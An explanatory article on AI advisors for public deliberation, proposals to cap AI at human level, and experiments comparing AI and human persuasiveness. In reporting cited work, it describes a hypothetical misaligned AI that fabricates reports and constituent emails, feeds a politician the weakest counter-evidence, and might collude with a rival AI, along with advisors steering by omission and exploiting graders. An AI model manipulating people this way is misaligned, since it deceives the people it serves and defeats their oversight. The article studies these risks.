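# The persuasive power of human-level AI advisors in public deliberation

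## What it means to deliberate with human-level AI advisors

An AI advisor is an AI system that answers questions and gives reasons while people make the decisions. Some writers on the future of AI want people to have such advisors during a reflection period, when a society puts off irreversible choices and deliberates about its values and its future. They also want to keep the advisors at roughly the ability of a skilled person, hoping that limited advisors would help people think without doing the thinking for them. Whether the limit would work depends on how persuasive an advisor can be within it. That is an open question, because AI systems have already out-persuaded human experts in text conversations. The subject draws on moral philosophy, proposals for governing AI, and experiments that measure how far people change their minds.

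### The reflection period

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Ord wants humanity to reduce those risks and keep them low, a condition he calls existential security. Humanity would then enter the Long Reflection to work out which kind of future would be best, and only then start building it. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, was already using the term "Long Reflection" in interviews in 2018 and returned to the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

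In passages copied into the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says humanity should use this period to reach a final answer about the best future. If moral questions have true answers, humanity should find the true one. If they do not, it should look for the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection, or, if convergence is impossible, the future that best reconciles the remaining views. Agreement is therefore important evidence that reflection is going well. Influence over the participants is a serious concern because a population that a clever speaker talked into agreement looks, from outside, much like one that reasoned its way there.

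Estimates of how long all this would take range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years, according to the *Long reflection* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's online forum. The entry also records an objection by the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Felix Stocker. They argue that to become safe enough to reflect, humanity would almost certainly have to decide the large and irreversible matters it meant to reflect on, such as global governance and space settlement. A limit on AI is open to a version of the same objection, since people would have to agree on it and enforce it before the reflection started, although they could later undo it.

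*Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a much shorter period of deliberation. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crosses an agreed technical threshold, and would use the month to hold an international convention on how to govern what comes next. The threshold should fall early enough to precede catastrophic risk and late enough that the delegates can use advanced AI to help them deliberate. Though a month of diplomacy differs greatly from a million years of philosophy, both would have undecided people take advice from AI before making choices they may be unable to reverse.

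### Between a ban and a superhuman guide

A society could keep AI out of its deliberation altogether, or it could give everyone a fast, nearly free superhuman advisor, an extreme that the researcher Carl Shulman explores in the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*. Shulman expects that if people could verify that these advisors had better judgment than any human, officials who ignored their advice would look negligent. In his scenario, voters and politicians would still make the decisions, but they would find it harder to go against the advice.

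The middle course combines ideas from several people. On the *AI Alignment Podcast* in 2018, MacAskill described a division of labor in which AI agents would do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, but people would still judge what is right and wrong. He thought it reckless to tell a very smart system to figure out what is right and then do it, although he allowed that decisions might pass to machines gradually over a very long time.

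The idea of a human-level ceiling comes from *Keep the Future Human* (2025), in which the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that governments should stop the development of AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people, and should favor controllable tools. The essay's last chapter, *The choice before us*, comes closest to stating the ceiling explicitly, saying that with hard global limits, "we can keep AI's general capability to approximately human level". Developers could still go further, given strong safety guarantees and "after a meaningful global dialogue". Aguirre would enforce the limits mainly by capping the computation that developers may use to train and run AI systems.

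In one scenario from *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber imagines that every person in the world has a trusted, truthful AI advisor during a global conversation about AI. The advisors point out what their users stand to lose from runaway AI progress. Because everyone knows that everyone else is getting advice of similar quality, a large majority discovers that it agrees, and the race stops. Goldhaber specifies that he is not imagining superhuman systems, and his later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, also assumes AI that is "powerful but not superhuman". However, he treats this as a description of the near future and does not propose a law to keep AI at that level.

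Others want AI development to continue until it reaches human level and then pause, partly because human-level systems could help with safety research. Dickens (2026) describes and opposes this view in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has a similar plan but doesn't set the limit at human level. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, until 2040. The plan depends on a verified deal between the United States and China, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, and on a cautious decade in which the slowdown stays reversible.

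The full package of a ceiling, advisors and a period of reflection is therefore more a composite of these proposals than any one author's program, so nobody has specified the advisors, including how persuasive they may be, in much detail.

### Persuading, informing and steering

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Suppose a resident asks an AI advisor whether her city should ban private cars from its center. The advisor estimates how a ban would affect air pollution, journey times and shop revenue, cites the studies behind each figure and says where the evidence is weak. It adds that the rest depends on how much she values quiet streets relative to convenience. She checks two of the figures and decides to support the ban. The advisor has persuaded her by informing her, because accurate, relevant reasons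 changed her mind and she was able to check them.

Now suppose the company that makes the advisor favors the ban. The advisor gives the same pollution figures but leaves out the cost of deliveries and the difficulties of residents who cannot walk far. It is steering her, which means moving her towards a conclusion that the advisor or its maker favors, whether or not the reasons support it. Researchers who study accuracy often count fact-checkable claims, which are statements that somebody could check as true or false. Every such claim in this conversation might be true, because the fault is in which facts the advisor includes.

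Manipulation is narrower. It means steering the listener by getting around her judgment. The advisor might invent a story about a child killed by a car on her street last year, or play on her fear of falling out with her neighbors. Philosophers dispute the exact boundary, but a useful test is whether the method would still work if she could see what the advisor was doing. The invented story fails this test because it would not persuade her if she knew it was false. Personalization, which means adapting arguments to what the advisor knows about the listener, is harder to classify. If the advisor knows that her son has asthma and opens with air quality, it may be giving her the fact that matters most to her, or it may be using her son's condition to rush her past other considerations.

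Goldhaber recognizes the danger of steering. He insists that nobody should build advisors to advocate a particular policy, because people would stop trusting them if a developer had written the answer in advance. He also expects AI companies to be tempted to build advisors that play down the dangers of AI, since they have an incentive to do so. They could do this in post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. A commercial preference at that stage would be enough to cause steering, even without the AI itself intending it.

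Some researchers use "persuasion" much more broadly. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) counts any directed influence on a person's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity, explicitly including deception. The definition covers building relationships with people and making some topics unpleasant to think about. This breadth is useful for a reflection period because an advisor could leave the resident's opinion of the car ban unchanged and still shape the outcome by drawing her attention away from alternatives such as a congestion charge.

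### How researchers measure a change of mind

Most experiments measure something narrower than that. Researchers ask participants how much they agree with a statement, such as "The city should ban private cars from its center", on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). They randomly assign each participant either to a persuasive conversation or message, or to a control group that gets neither or discusses something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone answers the same question again. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss a car ban probably differ from people who don't. With enough participants, it makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation or message.

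Take 200 residents, 100 in each group, with an average agreement of 40 in both at the start. After talking with an advisor that argues for the ban, the first group averages 52. The control group, which talked with the same advisor about cooking, averages 43, perhaps because merely answering the question twice made some people think again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

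(52 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 12 − 3 = 9 points.

Studies usually report this as 9 percentage points, which is the average change in residents' ratings, not the share of residents who switched sides. Everyone may have moved by 9, or half may have moved by 18 and the rest not at all. The political result depends on where people began, since a resident who goes from 45 to 54 has crossed the middle of the scale, while one who goes from 20 to 29 still opposes the ban.

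The figure is also uncertain. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for opinions of this kind, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (25²/100 + 25²/100), or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 16 points. An experiment of this size could show that the advisor had some effect but could hardly distinguish a weak persuader from a strong one. Comparing an AI with a human professional would require a third group and many more people.

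Some of the studies that Linch reviews use other measures. One counts real donations to a charity, and another has paid raters judge written arguments and ranks the AI's among those of human writers. The agreement scale remains the most common measure because it works for almost any topic. Its main weakness here is that it doesn't distinguish informing people from steering them. A nine-point gain looks the same whether it came from honest evidence or from leaving out the delivery costs, so anyone who wants to know which occurred has to examine the conversations.

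### What "human level" leaves open

A ceiling at human level needs a human to compare with. Aguirre himself finds the phrase wanting and asks "which humans, and at which capabilities". For persuasion, Linch offers four rough tiers:

- **The median person.**
- **The median professional at their own task**, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation.
- **The human peak**, where the examples include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk.
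- **Genuinely superhuman persuasion**, meaningfully better than all of these in several important respects.

Linch tentatively places current AI between the first two tiers. The tiers are far apart, and a rule that said only "human level" could permit anything up to the third. An advisor as gifted at conversation as Clinton would be within human range, but few people would want it arguing one side of a referendum with every voter.

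The examples at the peak also belong to different people, and nobody has both Kissinger's diplomacy and a top comedian's timing. An AI that matched the best human in each specialty would have a combination of abilities no person has ever had, even though it would not exceed human level in any one of them. Dickens's working definition has the same problem at a lower level of skill. He calls an AI human-level if it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans, but no single person can do that. Aguirre's ceiling is loose in another way, because he wants to keep the benefit of computers' ability "to process data in ways we cannot". An advisor under his limit might reason about as well as a capable person while drawing on far more reading than any person could manage.

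Aguirre and Dickens use "human level" to describe general ability, meaning competence across many kinds of intellectual work. This differs from persuasive ability, which is competence at changing minds. People often have one without the other; many excellent mathematicians are poor salespeople. The forum post *When "human level" is the wrong threshold for AI* argues that AI can reach many of the capabilities people care about without general reasoning. If persuasion is one of them, a regulator could test a system for general ability, find it safely below the ceiling, and miss the capability that matters most in an advisor. Persuasion is also hard to test. Linch considers it much less well understood than AI's abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

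A persuader's throughput, the amount of text it produces in a given time, can rise without any gain in intelligence. Aguirre's caps on computation partly address this, since he intends them to stop AI from running too fast as well as from becoming too powerful. But limiting how capable or fast each copy is does not limit how many copies can run, and developers can run as many as their computers allow. If a million residents each spent ten minutes with the advisor on the evening before a vote, the conversations would total about 167,000 hours. A human canvasser working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 80 years to hold them.

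Copies of an AI advisor also have the same faults, so their biases do not average out across listeners, even if each copy has only modest ability. A human advisor's prejudices reach the people who consult that advisor, but someone else's opposite prejudices may offset them.

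## Arguments for and against stopping at human-level advisors

The case for a human-level ceiling rests on the claims that a society can cope with advisors about as persuasive as skilled people and that it would struggle to cope with more capable ones. Some critics deny the first claim because they think an advisor below the ceiling could do serious damage. Others deny the second because they think either that people are too hard to persuade for an advisor's ability to matter much, or that a more capable advisor would mostly lead people to better conclusions.

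### How a ceiling might protect deliberation

Governments already depend on experts who are biased and who know more than the officials they advise. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and human reasoning, expects AI advisors to end up in a similar position. Democracies have survived even though technical advisors tend to exaggerate the threats their field studies, some have political leanings, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little. The commenter allows for one exception. If events became too complicated for officials to follow even with help from opposing advisors, and the simple default choices became catastrophic, officials would have to defer to the AI.

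If AI advisors stopped at human level, a capable official could usually follow their reasoning. But human advisors may have been tolerable for reasons that have little to do with their ability. Each could influence only a few decision makers, who mostly judged for themselves whether the advice was true and what the advisor stood to gain from it. An AI advisor that also summarizes an official's documents and conversations would take over part of that judgment, and it could do so for thousands of officials at once even if it were no more capable than a good human assistant.

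Supporters of a ceiling can also argue that people can check arguments made at their own level. A resident who cannot follow a mathematical proof has to trust the mathematician, but she can follow an argument about delivery costs and look for the mistake herself. This protects her well against false statements and bad logic, but much less against one-sided selection of evidence. Suppose there are ten equally good, independent studies of whether car bans help shops in city centers, and six suggest that they do while four suggest that they don't. Each favorable study should double her odds that bans help, and each unfavorable one should halve them. If she starts at even odds and reads all ten, she should end up at 2⁶ ÷ 2⁴, or 4 to 1 in favor. An advisor that shows her only the six favorable studies will take her to 64 to 1, and she could check all six without finding an error. However able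 that advisor is, she needs a second, independent one to show her the other four.

Another reason for confidence is that there may be a low limit to how persuasive anyone can be. A careful child can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superhuman player would have no advantage, whereas the strongest chess players are far better than everyone else. People who think persuasion is closer to tic-tac-toe point out that there is little evidence of extraordinary persuaders. Famous politicians usually rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and did not repeat this in a different political environment. Hypnotists depend on subjects who want to be hypnotized. Beyond a modest level of skill, salespeople succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

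In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the philosopher Dan Williams says he thinks persuasion depends on a reputation for being trustworthy and on evidence and arguments that listeners find convincing. Greater intelligence would therefore stop helping fairly soon, because the persuader would run out of good arguments for the conclusion. He is less sure about influence built up over a long period, where an AI system might have options beyond making a single argument.

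The historical record is weaker evidence than it seems of how persuasive a human-level advisor could be. Politicians had to say roughly the same thing to everyone, so their careers are evidence of what public speeches can achieve, but not of what private conversations with each voter could. A low maximum on persuasive power is also a poor argument for a ceiling on advisors' ability, because a ceiling protects against persuasion only if persuasive power keeps rising with general ability well beyond the human range. If listeners' resistance stops every persuader at about the level of a gifted politician, it would stop a superhuman advisor too.

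### How advisors could steer people from below the ceiling

Stopping at human-level advisors also helps only if AI doesn't become superhuman at persuasion before it reaches human-level general ability. In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If he is right, a regulator who watches general ability will act too late. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) supports the part of his forecast about persuasion, although being more persuasive than experts in conversation falls well short of being able to persuade anyone of anything.

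Evolution gives a reason to expect the opposite order, with AI overtaking humans at mathematics before persuasion. For a very long time, people who were good at persuasion have probably had more surviving children, while skill at proving theorems made little difference. Natural selection should therefore have made humans much better at persuasion than at mathematics, and so harder to overtake. This argument is plausible for a cult leader's hold over followers, which depends on physical presence, group pressure and sometimes drugs. It is less plausible for written argument, because an AI system learns from an enormous amount of text by human persuaders and doesn't have to rediscover what they knew.

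An advisor would not need to be far more persuasive than people, either, because a small shift in opinion can decide a close vote. Imagine that residents' opinions of the car ban follow a bell curve with an average of 48 on the 0 to 100 scale and a standard deviation of 25, and that everyone above 50 votes for the ban. About 47% would vote for it, and it would fail. If an advisor moved every resident up by 3 points, the share would rise to about 52% and the ban would pass. A good human campaigner might well move one voter by 3 points but could not talk to all of them. This example assumes that the advisor moves everyone in the same direction and that the effect lasts until the vote. If a rival advisor pushed equally hard against the ban, the average would stay at 48.

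An AI advisor may also gain influence through its track record and its control of information, not only through eloquence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about AI systems with goals their makers did not intend, imagines a busy politician who relies on one. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that a longtime human advisor is secretly undermining the politician. The chief of staff happens to mention that the man has been absent lately. An AI-fabricated think tank report makes his past foreign policy suggestions look misguided, and angry emails arrive from constituents, some of whom do not exist. When the politician asks for opposing evidence, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

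In this story, the politician believes the AI even without a brilliant argument, because its surprising claims have usually turned out to be true and because people nearby, who use the same AI, believe it too. Officials who check every piece of advice also work more slowly than rivals who don't, which discourages doubt. The post suggests that much of this persuasion would involve highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, without explicit lies. According to the post, the AI could get people to accept something slightly outside the range of normal opinion, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

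A competing AI could expose the deception. The post presents this as one of the better hopes but also gives reasons to doubt it. The second system might collude with the first or never see the relevant exchange. If the two did argue in front of the politician, the politician might stop trusting both, pick a favorite, or dismiss the episode as an ordinary AI mistake.

A human-level ceiling would forbid the AI that the post assumes, which outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. But a human-level advisor could still build a good record, which takes only a run of useful advice, and filter someone's reading, which takes only access to it. The ceiling would make doubting the AI less of a disadvantage. If the AI is only as good as a capable chief of staff, a politician who gets a second opinion loses little to rivals who don't. The commenter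 who compared AI with technical advisors argues in reply that the post really describes a temptation to defer to a very competent advisor, and that "persuasion" is the wrong name for it. Limiting the AI's competence would reduce that temptation even if it didn't make the AI less eloquent.

An advisor could also steer people without anyone planning it. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman describes a model that learns continually from its conversations with the whole world and "subtly convinces you of something" without any intention. He finds this scarier than the familiar fears of malicious users and rebellious machines. This kind of influence doesn't require unusual ability in any single conversation, so capping ability at human level would do little to prevent it.

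### Whether people can recognize good philosophical advice

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy, thinks that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. His worry applies especially to a reflection period. People can often catch a bad argument in engineering because the structure fails, and in mathematics because somebody finds the gap in the proof. Philosophy has no comparable test, so people can only judge a moral argument by whether it seems good to them, and nobody has a settled account of what makes such judgments reliable. Judging by the pace of similar fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics, Dai expects solving metaphilosophy to take decades at least.

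Training could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer wants an AI advisor to become better at moral philosophy and pays professional philosophers to grade its arguments. The advisor will learn to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing, including bad ones whose flaws they tend to miss. Dai suspects that exploiting human judgment in this way may be easier for AI than making real philosophical progress. *Risks from AI persuasion*, another forum post, similarly warns that developers might solve alignment in the narrow sense of making AI do what they intend, while humanity still lacks the philosophical competence to keep persuasive AI from doing harm.

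Advisors do not need superhuman skill to mislead intelligent people. Human philosophers have defended incompatible moral theories for centuries, and most of those theories must be wrong if any is right. But people have lived with this problem for a long time. They can suspend judgment on a clever argument, or refuse to act on it until others have attacked it, and they do not need a theory of good philosophy to do either. A reflection period gives them time for both. Dai's worry is most serious when the period ends and people have to act on what they have come to believe.

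*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (*Philosophy and Technology*, 2026) gives a related warning, predicting that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes. If such AI could argue as convincingly for false conclusions as for true ones, finding an argument convincing would no longer be much reason to believe it. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, meaning something that removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may be right today, but its reading is no reason to think so. Even a listener who heard only honest arguments would lose out, because she could not tell that they were honest. This is a good reason to cap AI's persuasive power, provided the cap is low enough that bad arguments still fail to convince careful listeners.

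If the defense takes decades to build, the length of the pause becomes important. MacAskill supports a pause at human level and thinks that even a short one would be worth a lot. He argues that the benefit grows no faster than the logarithm of the time gained. On a logarithmic curve, stretching six months to a year adds as much as stretching ten years to twenty, and it is much easier to arrange. Dai replies that several problems have to be solved together, and he offers a formula to show why this matters. Let the chance of solving one problem after *x* years be

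f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10).

The chance of solving a single problem is 50% at the start, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. If success requires solving four independent problems, the chance is f(x)⁴, or about 6% at the start, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty. The second decade then adds slightly more than the first. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the two men can agree about how progress on each problem slows and still disagree about whether a brief ceiling is worth much.

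### Why persuasive power might matter little

Others think that both sides overrate persuasion. People reject most of what they hear unless it fits what they already believe, comes with an argument they find convincing, or comes from a source they have reason to trust. The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier call this epistemic vigilance. Williams, who draws on their work in the Hear This Idea interview, stresses that people finely adjust this vigilance to the situation, and says that he trusts his mother in almost everything but not when they are playing poker.

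On this view, producing more persuasive text achieves little because text was never scarce. The internet is already full of material denying climate change, and most people neither read it nor believe it. A persuader has to compete for people's limited attention, most of which goes to sources they consider credible. Credibility takes time to earn and can be lost quickly. If a source fools people with a faked video, its rivals have a strong incentive to expose it, and the people who were fooled will trust that source less.

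McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, accepts much of this and still worries about persuasive AI, mainly because a few powerful actors could come to dominate the arguments in circulation. But McKenna doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, since humans evolved to look for signs that a speaker doesn't have their interests at heart. The economist Tyler Cowen replied similarly to Altman in their interview, saying that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, adds that people can decline to listen. In a comment in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), he notes that participants in the experiments talked with the persuader for an average of 14 minutes, which most people would not do in a world full of persuasive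 text.

These points apply much better to strangers than to advisors. A resident who asks her own AI advisor a question is already paying attention to it. Vigilance is also less useful to her. She will consider whether the advisor knows the subject and whether it is on her side, and if it has helped her with her taxes and her son's asthma, it will seem to meet both tests. Williams can discount what his mother says at poker because he knows she wants to win, but the resident may not know that the company behind her advisor wants a car ban.

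Resistance to persuasion also has a downside. Williams thinks people are often too suspicious of reliable sources, and that this explains more of their mistakes than gullibility does. If he is right, a society could spend years reflecting with excellent advisors and hardly change its views. He also limits his reassurance to AI roughly like the systems that existed when he spoke, only better, and declines to predict what superintelligence would do. Someone who shares his confidence about the first and his uncertainty about the second has a reason to support stopping at human-level advisors.

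### What a ceiling could cost

If people change their minds because someone has shown them good reasons, deliberation is working as it should. A rule that left advisors worse at finding and explaining good reasons would defeat part of the purpose of the reflection period.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) discusses two studies in which AI systems were most persuasive when they offered facts and evidence. He calls this good news for human rationality, since it suggests that there are no magic words that open a person's mind. He notes that writers have been able to fill books with lies for centuries, yet this has never let them persuade anyone of anything they liked. If AI systems start to spread falsehoods, he expects people to trust them less, which would give the long-run advantage to whoever's case best fits the truth. In a later comment, he adds that AI could be a positive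 force if it leaves citizens better informed.

The studies support only part of this. They suggest that people respond to what looks like evidence, and the resident who saw six of the ten studies saw real evidence. Losing trust will correct an advisor only if people discover its errors. They soon discover a bad restaurant recommendation or a failed forecast, but they may never find out that advice about which values should guide the next thousand years was wrong.

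*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) makes a different case for persuasion by reasons. Binder argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. A persuader can offer any one listener only a limited number of such deals, so the most powerful persuaders put themselves at the center of a network. They learn what everyone wants, arrange exchanges that leave all parties better off, and take a share of the gains, much as a financial market maker profits from the gap between buying and selling prices.

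Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who turned the weak post of Democratic leader in the US Senate into a powerful one. Senators got their committee seats largely by seniority, which often didn't give them the seats they wanted. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange assignments until many had seats they valued more. He also found out who needed campaign money and who needed only to be seen voting a certain way, and he used both in his trades. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but dealt with him because they gained from the deals.

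A reflection period would require a great deal of searching for compromises. If people cannot agree on the best future, Ord's fallback is to reconcile their views, which means looking for arrangements that very different groups would all accept. Binder expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to search far more possible trades than any human could, so limiting advisors to human level might leave some of the best compromises undiscovered.

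Binder does not conclude that such persuasion is safe. Each deal may benefit the person who accepts it while giving the dealmaker a little more power over everyone. Suppose an AI offers each of 1,000 delegates a deal worth 5 units to her. Every accepted deal also strengthens the AI and leaves each of the 1,000 delegates 0.01 units worse off. A delegate who accepts gains 4.99 units whatever the others do, so all of them accept. Each then receives 5 units but loses 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, ending up 5 units worse off than if nobody had dealt with the AI, even though no one lied and every delegate made a sensible choice based on accurate information.

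The same account offers arguments both for and against a cap on ability. Competition between AI dealmakers would normally reduce the share each could take, but Binder fears that a slightly smarter system could find better trades, use the proceeds to improve its position, and get further ahead of its rivals. A cap would remove one source of that advantage, but a system could still gain an advantage by knowing more people's wishes. Johnson, for example, gained his power with human intelligence and a good memory for what senators wanted.

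Stopping at human-level advisors could also reduce safety. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* cites Dai's argument that an AI competent enough at strategy might recognize that letting AI improve itself without control is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. A ceiling set too low could rule out the advisor best able to give that warning. A comment on the post adds that AI improves fastest where data and feedback are plentiful, as in games, mathematics and programming, and lags in philosophy and long-range strategy. If good judgment in those fields comes only with a large rise in general ability, a ceiling would leave society with advisors that are fluent and well read but weak on the questions it most wants to answer.

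More ability alone would not make an advisor wise. The same post warns of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. It compares a good advisor to a doctor, who serves the patient's health even when the patient would prefer a different answer, and who also has duties to public health. It also warns that if different groups rely on advisors with different attitudes to risk, some may follow cautious advice while others race ahead. Removing the ceiling on ability would fix neither problem, so critics of the ceiling cannot assume that more capable advisors would be wise.

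### Five factual disputes

Much of the disagreement turns on matters of fact.

The most basic question is whether AI already persuades better than people do. If it does, comparing AI advisors with biased human experts understates the risk, and capping AI's general ability near today's level would come too late to keep its persuasiveness within the human range. The answer may depend on which people AI is compared with.

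People also disagree about whether limiting an AI's general ability limits how persuasive it is. If developers can make a modestly capable system highly persuasive through post-training, or by letting it produce more text, regulators would have to limit persuasion directly.

The fear of private, tailored conversations and Binder's picture of a dealmaker who knows what everyone wants both depend on the assumption that personal data makes an advisor more persuasive. If personalization adds little, a persuader could do almost as well by giving everyone the same good argument, and privacy rules would do little to protect people from being steered.

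Stafford's optimism depends on accurate and balanced arguments being more persuasive than inaccurate or selective ones, at least over time, and not just on facts being persuasive. If accurate arguments do have this advantage, capping advisors at human level would give up a way of moving society towards the truth. Otherwise, a more persuasive advisor would just be better at changing people's minds, whether towards true beliefs or false ones.

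Finally, the danger of a slight persuasive edge depends on whether its effects last and add up. A shift of 3 points that fades within a week affects a vote only if the conversation happens shortly before it. Over a reflection period of many years, the effects of repeated conversations might accumulate, or each might fade before the next conversation starts.

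## How AI persuaders compare with people

Whether AI persuades better than people depends on when the study was done and which people AI was compared with. Until mid-2025, experiments suggested that the two were about equally persuasive. Later ones have mostly found AI more persuasive, even than people who persuade for a living. The models improved over that time, but the experiments also changed. Early studies often compared a short AI-written message with one by an ordinary person, while later ones tested AI in live conversation and recruited much stronger human opponents.

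### Parity in the early experiments

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined experiments that directly compared people with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The search produced 112 distinct records, but only seven studies met the criteria. Those studies had 17,422 participants and made 12 comparisons between AI and people.

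These studies measured persuasion on different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (average with AI − average with humans) ÷ standard deviation

N is the number of participants, and the first bracket corrects a slight overestimate in small samples. Suppose 100 residents read an AI's case for the car ban and their agreement averages 52, while another 100 read a human's case and average 50. If the standard deviation is 25 points, g is 0.996 × 2 ÷ 25, or about 0.08.

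The seven studies averaged a g of 0.02 in AI's favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. With a standard deviation of 25, that is a lead of half a point on a 100-point scale, with an interval from about 1 point in favor of humans to about 2 in favor of AI. A g near zero means that AI did about as well as the people it competed with, and both may still have been persuasive.

The results behind this average varied considerably, and about three quarters of that variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, early OpenAI models, and seven tested a single written message with no conversation. Some studies measured support for a policy, while one asked participants how effective a message seemed, which doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

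The studies also compared AI with different human persuaders. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes experiments from late 2022 in which ordinary people wrote the competing messages. Another study used messages from a public health authority. Nearly half of all participants came from a single study that compared one of Anthropic's Claude models with short campaign videos and found no significant difference.

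Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences by analyzing the model, the subject and the format together. AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was about half a standard deviation higher in live conversation than with a single message. However, the analysis estimates six numbers from 12 results, and it implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns in the data. The benefit of conversation is plausible, but this analysis is weak evidence for it. Their search for studies ended on May 22, 2025, so the overall finding of parity applies to models from before that date.

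### Paid persuaders and experienced debaters

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), had already found AI more persuasive than people. Philipp Schoenegger was the lead author of its first version. The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took it alone. The others chatted with a persuader, without knowing whether it was another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. To encourage effort, they paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

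Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when they argued for the wrong one. The lead may be smaller for right answers because people followed both Claude and humans more than 85% of the time in those cases, which left Claude little room to do better.

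Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, so it raised people's quiz scores more when it was honest and lowered them more when it was misleading. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Those with an honest persuader got 82% right if the persuader was Claude and 78% if it was a human. Those with a misleading persuader got 55% right with Claude and 62% with a human.

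Not every model was clearly more persuasive than people. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got participants to choose the answer it argued for 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for human persuaders. That difference could be due to chance, but DeepSeek v3 was significantly better at misleading participants. The human figures came from the first experiment, which makes this comparison less reliable.

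Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. Claude began about 13 points ahead of human persuaders and lost roughly one point per question, so it was about 4 points ahead by the tenth. Most of the decline occurred when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had once remained confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

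This supports the idea that people adjust their trust when a source proves unreliable, and suggests that they do so more readily with AI. But these quiz takers could catch a bad argument because they already felt sure of the answer, and people seeking advice on moral questions seldom feel that sure.

The human persuaders in this study were ordinary online workers. Despite the payments, they wrote an average of only 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude used more words expressing total conviction, such as "completely", and that this might explain part of its lead.

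Against stronger opponents, an AI won about half the time. For *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced debaters. In these debates, two sides argue for and against a motion. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who had taken part, and they gave the AI the win 51.2% of the time. The AI ranked sixth among the 21 debaters on average score.

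Even if all 500 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about ±4 points, so the result cannot show whether the AI was slightly better or slightly worse than its opponents. The raters generally scored it higher for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality. They were also judging a contest, which is different from being the target of persuasion, although their own opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won.

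### Voters and campaign advertisements

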